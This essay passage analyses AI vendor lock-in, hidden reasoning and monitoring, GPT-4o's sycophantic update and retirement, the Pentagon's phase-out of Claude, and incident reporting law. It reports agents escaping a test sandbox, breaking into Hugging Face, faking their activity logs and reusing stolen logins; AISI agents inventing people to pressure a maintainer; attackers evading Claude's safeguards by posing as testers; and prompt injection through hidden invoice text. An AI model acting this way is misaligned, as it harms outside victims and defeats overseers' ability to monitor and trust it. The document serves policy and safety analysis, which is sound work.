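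The article also claims that developers can't easily search, edit or export the facts that a provider stores in memory for them. It doesn't name a service with this limitation, and the claim isn't true of the memory in Anthropic's consumer app. But the risk is real for any firm that lets an agent service hold the only copy of those facts.

The same applies to evaluations, the test cases and scores that a firm uses to check its agent. Suppose the wholesaler had 200 test invoices, some with hidden instructions, stored only in its provider's system. If it couldn't export them, it couldn't run the same tests on another provider's agent before switching, and would have to guess whether the new agent was safer.

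### What a monitor loses, and why providers encrypt

Encryption leaves part of the trace readable. For the invoice with white text, a monitoring program could still record what the agent did, but not why. The reasoning might show that the agent took the hidden text for a real request from the supplier, or that it misread a number. The wholesaler would need to know which, because the two errors have different remedies.

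Compressed sessions are a bigger worry. The compressed item might still contain the hidden instruction after the invoice had dropped out of the conversation. A monitor that scanned everything the agent could currently read would miss the instruction because it couldn't decrypt the item.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives two reasons for the encryption. The main one is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the output of a more capable one. Anthropic says that people do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that the copies can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The other is privacy, because reasoning can contain personal information that a leaked transcript would otherwise expose.

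Some users got around the encryption by editing earlier messages in a conversation so that Claude would decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic's newest models therefore reject a request if someone has changed the messages before the reasoning, unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. On several slightly older models, this restriction applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

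OpenAI's design also has a privacy benefit. Because the customer stores the encrypted item and sends it back, OpenAI can continue a long job without keeping the customer's data.

These are good reasons, even though preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's business. They justify hiding reasoning from the public but don't require hiding it from everyone. With the customer's consent, the provider could decrypt the reasoning for a single disputed payment and show it to an investigator. This would be little help in copying the model, which takes a huge number of examples. At present, the wholesaler would have to rely on a summary, which might leave out the important sentence.

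Full access might also become less useful over time. New America cites research suggesting that a model's written reasoning may become harder to monitor as companies train models for results.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that the model endorsed harmful statements.

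OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes in the model's training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial, but together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases users' stored memories made the problem worse.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. Its general tests looked good, and a small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

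By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so all users had the earlier version back about four days after the release, without having to do anything.

This is good evidence that central control can make AI safer. If millions of people had been running their own copies, many would have kept the faulty version for months. But central control was also how the fault reached everyone within two days, and OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

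Easier switching might not have helped. The users in the trial preferred the sycophantic version, so some people might have switched to it. A fault that users enjoy is hard for a market to correct, and in this case the provider's staff were better placed to notice it.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying users could soon choose GPT-4o again.

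Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from that week. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had lost a "partner in my creative business" without warning. Many objected above all to losing the choice, and posts with this complaint were more likely to mention users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning, so the reaction wasn't limited to English speakers.

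In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. This let OpenAI protect vulnerable users without withdrawing GPT-4o, but it also meant that someone who selected GPT-4o couldn't be sure which model was answering.

OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, 190 days after its first attempt to do so. The company said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share equals 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and it probably understates demand because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

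Some business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised assistants until 3 April. Everyone else's old conversations continued with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Accounts differ on whether developers lost GPT-4o too. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended API access in February, while OpenAI said the model would stay in the API. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) largely resolves the conflict. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, but it kept older fixed versions. The newest of those was from November 2024, so developers could no longer get the later version that many ChatGPT users had been defending.

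Attachment matters for safety because people may resist the withdrawal of a model that is bad for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its removal. OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, and a member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned".

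OpenAI cited low use and better replacements, not safety, when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. The case therefore shows that protest can delay an ordinary retirement by six months, but not that it would stop a provider from withdrawing a model in an emergency. OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o at any time.

Portable memory would have done little for these GPT-4o users. They still had their accounts and old conversations, but they missed the way the model replied, which only OpenAI could restore. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* argues that leaving an assistant is psychologically hard when its memory is very personal, and that portability should make it easier. That may be true of people who can rebuild what they had. Lai describes earlier research which found that, after the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on another service.

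## The Pentagon's removal of Claude: how long it takes to change models

OpenAI could take GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in a day because it ran the service. A customer that wants to stop using a model has to replace it in every system that depends on it, and large organisations rarely do this in public. One public example is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which took about seven months in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

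The removal followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over whether Anthropic's contract could rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, not an accident caused by Claude. The case therefore shows what it takes to change models, but not how an organisation behaves when it thinks a model is dangerous.

### A dispute about two uses

In March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon mainly used Claude to search and summarise intelligence reports. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

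The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. It also said a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use, as Fortune (2026) reported.

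The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to block particular uses. The version for national security users gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Pentagon was therefore tied to one provider without the central monitoring that defenders of lock-in expect in return.

After talks failed in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one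 in a challenge under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

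The closest thing to a failure in the California case happened outside the military. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The California judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so it could keep removing Claude even though it had lost that case.

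### Seven months

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban, with six months to phase Claude out |
| 3 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | A memo orders removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
| 2 April | Another memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order |
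| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports the later deadlines. The April memo was almost identical to the earlier one but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk.

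Much of the time went into passing the order down. The Air Force's version was less than a page long but came seven weeks after the April memo. The laboratory had warned some contractors earlier, but by the time it sent its notice in July, 98 of the 180 days had passed.

The technical work also started slowly. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to begin moving operations in Iran to other products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

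Accounts differ on when Maven moved off Claude. The 90% estimate came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had negotiated with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) described Maven's move to other models as recent. Both could be right if Palantir changed most of Maven in the summer and some users kept Claude until the end. The move took perhaps four months if Michael is right, and closer to seven on the BBC's account.

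It is also unclear whether "stopped" includes the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. The agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

### What had to change

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that it was simple to take one model out and install another. Reworking everything people had built around Claude was slower. In March, Air Force Times collected predictions from staff and contractors that can now be compared with the outcome.

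| Cost | Prediction in March | Outcome by October |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging the model | Quick | Several replacements in use |
| Rebuilding prompts and workflows | Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven | Finished, in summer or autumn depending on the account |
| Recertification | 12 to 18 months to replace an existing system | About 90% of classified work moved in just over six months |
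| Retraining staff | Much longer than exchanging the model | Unknown |
| Agents lost | Developers would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data | Unknown |

The recertification estimate came from Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government. It was too pessimistic for most of the classified work, though it was plausible because Anthropic's top-secret clearance had taken 18 months of vetting. Putting a new model into an approved platform may take less time than approving a new system. The Pentagon may also have shortened its checks, saving time but accepting more risk.

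Retraining staff on a new model poses a safety risk in addition to taking time. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. They may therefore be most likely to miss errors just after the switch, even if the new model is better on average.

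Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often build on one another's products, so a user may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. The laboratory's July notice gave contractors about three weeks to search their systems and report back. Companies that use agents will have the same difficulty, because MCP and A2A don't require anyone to name the model behind an agent.

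Replacing agents is probably harder than the Pentagon's experience suggests. Kahn described Claude on the classified networks as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and said it had no connection to weapons. A company whose agent sends payments and changes customer records would have more permissions to set up again and more actions to test. Anthropic also didn't obstruct the change, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's systems off Claude. A less willing provider could have slowed the work.

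### Whether the change did harm

Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

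Neither man is neutral, since Michael represented the Pentagon in the dispute and Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. They offered users' impressions and a general assurance, which can't show whether analysts missed more reports or made more mistakes in the months after the change.

The evidence of harm is mostly from the first weeks. One official told Air Force Times that staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude used to do. A contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A temporary loss of productivity is therefore quite likely, but the replacements have improved since March, so these early reports are weak evidence of a lasting one.

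In September, an official told Vincent that work they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where they couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. A different model under the same restrictions would have the same problem.

### Can AI do the migration?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that agents will take over the hassle of switching. It acknowledges that lock-in would still last where customers can't export important information, or where the people and companies they deal with refuse to move.

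The paper predicts that work like rebuilding Maven's prompts and workflows will come to take little effort. Palantir finished that work within months, although it is unknown how much of it AI did. The order also took away Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which Pentagon developers had widely used to write software and which could have helped with the rebuilding. An agent can make it easier to leave a provider, but a customer who relies on that provider's agent for the move may lose access to it partway through.

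Coordination was a bigger obstacle, even though the Pentagon could order its units and contractors to switch, a power the plumbing wholesaler doesn't have over its suppliers. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, hoping the two sides would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a new model or keep the option of returning to Claude. Easier migration would not have removed these doubts, and it might even have encouraged people to wait, since they could have switched at the last minute.

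The paper is less convincing about approvals. It lists "ensuring compliance continuity" among the migration tasks that agents can take over. An agent can fill in the forms and run the tests, but an official still has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and take responsibility for that decision. The paper's broader argument applies better here: human checking becomes the bottleneck as machine work gets cheaper, and using AI to check AI can create false confidence because both may miss the same errors.

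However, the Pentagon's approvals seem to have taken much less time than Saunders expected, so the length of this delay isn't fixed either. A determined organisation can switch faster by putting more people on the checks or by accepting less evidence, but accepting less evidence also makes the switch more dangerous.

The case supports the paper's distinction between migration work and other kinds of lock-in more than its prediction that switching costs will fall close to zero. It is a single case, and few customers have the Pentagon's authority or budget.

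### If the model had been dangerous

If the Pentagon had learned in March that a certain phrase in a document made Claude invent details in its intelligence summaries, a six-month phase-out would have been far too slow. Commanders would have had to decide what to use the next morning. They could have kept using Claude with extra checks, switched to a model that few people had tested, or gone back to working by hand.

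The military kept using Claude during the actual phase-out, including in the war with Iran. This was defensible because nobody had found a dangerous fault in it. In an emergency, the time a switch takes matters as much as the money. The wholesaler compared risk with switching cost as if the move were immediate. If a faulty model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each month, the risk is about 7% over a seven-month phase-out and about 0.2% over a one-week change.

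Planning strikes by hand may not be realistic either. According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is 4,000 hours of work instead of four. Even if Sankar exaggerates, people could not take over the same volume of work overnight, so the military would have to plan far fewer strikes or check each one much less carefully.

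The Pentagon's exemption rule would also be a problem. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could apply to keep Claude past the deadline for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists", if they submitted a plan to reduce the risk. The rule is reasonable when the model works properly, but it would keep a dangerous model in the jobs where a mistake could do the most damage.

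### Several suppliers and a tested fallback

Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He was mainly worried that the model might fall behind its competitors. But relying on one model would also make an urgent withdrawal difficult.

In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was less about the Anthropic lawsuits than about the government's dependence on single suppliers. She warned that officials would still have to apply the policy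 contract by contract.

By October the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can download and run itself. Sankar says the people who build applications choose which model to use. This makes it unlikely that the whole Pentagon would lose its AI at once, but a particular application may still depend on one model. If a team had built and tested its software only with Grok, withdrawing Grok would put that team in much the same position as Maven's developers in March.

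A fallback that could take over within a day or two would need more preparation:

- security approval for the other model in the same system
- prompts, tools and permissions that already work with it
- test cases that the customer keeps itself and runs whenever either model changes
- a list of where each model is in use, including inside suppliers' products
- staff who have used the fallback for real work

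The wholesaler could do this on a small scale. If it handles 400 invoices a month, it could send 20 of them (5%) through another provider's model. That would reveal a broken connection or a missing rule, such as the one about telephoning suppliers before paying into a new account. It would almost certainly not reveal a fault that affects one payment in 10,000, so the firm would also need test invoices with hidden instructions.

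The fallback only has to do the essential work safely until the customer finds something better, so an older or slower model might be enough. But it needs to fail in different ways from the main model. Buying from another company doesn't guarantee this, because its product may run on the same underlying model, and even two unrelated models may both follow the same hidden instruction.

Keeping a fallback ready also costs money every year, for an emergency that may never happen. The customer pays for two sets of approvals and tests, and gives one more company's software access to sensitive data. For the Pentagon, a fallback is probably worth it, at least for targeting and intelligence. For the wholesaler, a manual procedure for urgent payments might be better value, because eight people can still pay a few invoices by hand.

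Part of the memorandum could make an urgent withdrawal harder. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the appeals court's fear of a model shutting down during an operation, but it also means that a provider could not restore an earlier version overnight on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. If Anthropic or OpenAI found a dangerous fault in a model it had supplied to the military, it would have to warn the government and wait for permission to fix it. The memorandum's public text defines "AI incident response" but doesn't specify whom the provider should warn or how quickly.

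## Two intrusions by AI agents: who noticed and who was told

Companies also have trouble knowing whom to warn, especially when one company's agent attacks another company. In 2025 Anthropic caught a group of spies who were using Claude Code because their activity was recorded on Anthropic's servers. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed first, but it didn't learn whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended.

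### Anthropic finds spies in its own records

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

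Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It told the public in November, about two months after detecting the group.

The case supports the claim that a closed service makes monitoring easier. Each victim could see at most the attack on its own systems, but all of Claude's work passed through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could connect the 30 targets. It could also cut off the group's access to Claude without waiting for any victim to notice. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have had these records or any accounts to ban.

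Still, the group got past Claude's safeguards for a while. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic caught them because of their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, so a more patient group might have gone undetected for longer. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, which makes it hard to judge how quickly the company caught the group.

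Anthropic also saw only part of the operation. The group's own software kept track of the overall attack and gave Claude one task at a time. Anthropic couldn't see any use the group might have made of other companies' models. It found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, whose work Anthropic couldn't follow.

Even the part that Anthropic could see was unreliable, because Claude often exaggerated. It reported stolen logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. A transcript in which Claude claims to have stolen a password is therefore weak evidence that it did. The victim's logs would show whether anyone had used the password.

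Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical indicators, such as internet addresses that other organisations could look for in their logs. It may have shared these privately with the authorities and industry partners. But if the group also attacked a company that Anthropic failed to identify, the public report would not have helped that company find out.

### Hugging Face finds an attacker it cannot name

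In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, with fewer safeguards than the public version.

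The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet | |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, rebuild it and resume testing | |
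| 11–13 July | | Agents break into production systems; Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | | Discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and contacts the company | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
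| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several of the alerts were related. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

Much of this evidence survived by luck. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs it recovered while stopping the attack. The agents had left the logs on another company's cloud system, which they had used as a base. Hugging Face also found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

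OpenAI also made the connection partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was about a separate set of attacks on its own systems, and staff found the Hugging Face logins while investigating it. Hugging Face had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Neither company publicly identified the source until they had compared records, which might have taken much longer if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend. OpenAI (2026) initially announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is a rather flattering account of the discovery.

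This counts against a simple argument for lock-in. OpenAI controlled the models, the harness and the test environment, so its trace was about as complete as a company can have. Yet it missed an attack that Hugging Face, the target, caught within days. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how important they were. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that it could have acted earlier on some of these signs.

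OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning much more widely, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to show that a monitor would have caught an attack we already understand than to show that it will catch the next one. The test also ran without the monitoring OpenAI uses in its products, so the case is weaker evidence about ChatGPT than about research inside AI companies.

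Central control helped once OpenAI understood the problem, as it had with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI stopped the tests and had shut down nearly all work with the prototype's family of models by 23 July.

Outsiders have been able to check only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an inquiry they carried out over a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that around 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

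But the inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so they could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in May. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

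### What a victim needs from a stranger's provider

Hugging Face had not hired OpenAI's agents, so it had no service contract that let it demand their records. The two companies at least knew each other, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. The wholesaler in the same position might not know anyone at OpenAI.

A victim first has to find out whose agent is attacking it. Signed web requests would have helped little here because the agents used other people's accounts and sent traffic through other companies' services. Hugging Face could have asked each of those companies where the traffic had come from, much as carriers trace a telephone call. It could also have sent a sample of the attacker's commands to the main AI companies and asked them to search their records. That would only work if someone at each company had the job of answering.

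The victim also needs that person to be able to stop the agent. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by 13 July, but OpenAI kept running the tests for another week. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. These rules depend mainly on OpenAI noticing the problem itself. A call from a victim, such as one from Hugging Face on 12 July, should be able to trigger the same process.

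After the attack, Hugging Face could replace every login it knew the agents had taken, but it needed OpenAI to tell it about any others. The agents had posted stolen logins on an internal message board where other agents could use them, and had stored files on outside services. A useful notice would therefore list what the agents took, where copies might be and whether any agent could still use them, and would preserve the original traces for investigators.

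Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen logins private. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready. This is a practical argument against depending on one provider, though smaller companies may not have the hardware to run one. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for security work, but a victim needs such access on the day of the attack.

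Other companies also needed a warning. On 28 July OpenAI said its agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Its technical report names the cloud company Modal, where the agents had broken into a customer's application, but calls another company only "Organization 1". In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief update with Hugging Face's 23-page account. Private notices can protect victims from embarrassment, but they reach only the companies the provider has identified.

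### The UK institute's 19 unauthorised actions

The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that its own agents had targeted outsiders. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all test runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

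In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that some cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on people being careful.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the agents believe they could not solve the challenge as intended, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

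Responsibility in this case was divided among four organizations, an arrangement that may become common. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models, AISI ran the agents, and GitHub hosted the accounts and code the agents left behind. AISI could end the runs itself, but it needed GitHub to remove the accounts and code and to warn the users an agent had contacted. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report and said it had also contacted other affected parties.

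### What the law requires

OpenAI and AISI both disclosed their incidents, but a company may prefer not to. Several laws now require reports, but they differ in who must report and which events they cover. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports under *SB 53*, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. The GDPR is also relevant because agents often handle personal data.

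| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest AI models | The same kind of incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
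| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| GDPR, since 2018 | The organisation that decides how the personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The national data protection authority | Normally 72 hours |

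The AI Act has another reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but that duty would not normally cover an agent that pays invoices.

The Hugging Face break-in apparently did not have to be reported in California. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, which covers four kinds of incident, and three of those kinds require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

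The remaining kind requires no injury or damage, but the model must have used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must have happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the break-in might meet the first two conditions but that the last would be the hardest to meet. The August finding that agents had faked their logs strengthens the case for deception but does less to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

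They object that a developer may have to finish a difficult investigation before it knows whether it must report, although a main purpose of reporting is to start one. They propose a wider duty to report that covers loss of control and similar failures before anyone is hurt. A developer could send a short notice first and the details later. This seems sensible, because a short notice takes little effort and the authorities can ignore those that turn out to be minor. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, now wants the state to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

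It is also uncertain whether EU rules required a report. Under the voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the prototype that did most of the damage wasn't for sale. The break-in also may not have caused the kind of harm that must be reported under the Act.

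A report to a regulator might not have helped Hugging Face either. None of the three AI laws requires a developer to warn a company that its agents have attacked. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with other parts of government. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, so Hugging Face could have sent the state its evidence, but the state would still have had to identify the developer.

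### One agent from three companies

Suppose the wholesaler is in the EU and its invoice agent combines a model from one company, a harness from another and an accounting tool from a third. Hidden text in an invoice makes the agents of forty firms each pay €10,000 to a fraudster, for a total loss of €400,000.

Probably nobody would have to report this as an AI incident. The state laws would not apply, because nobody was injured, the loss is far below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer. Under the AI Act, the developer might have to report the thefts if they counted as serious harm to property, but it may never learn about them. It saw only requests to change suppliers' bank details, which are normal for an invoice agent. The harness company has a fuller record of each job but no duty under these AI laws to report it. The accounting company logged forty successful changes.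 If the victims go to the police, they may not know which model was involved.

If the agents emailed customers' personal bank details to a stranger, the GDPR would probably require each of the forty firms to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The harness and accounting companies would have to tell the firms without undue delay if they process the data on the firms' behalf. The GDPR is the only one of the four laws that requires suppliers to pass information along the chain. The authorities could still receive forty separate reports that don't name the model, and might treat one fault as forty unrelated mistakes.

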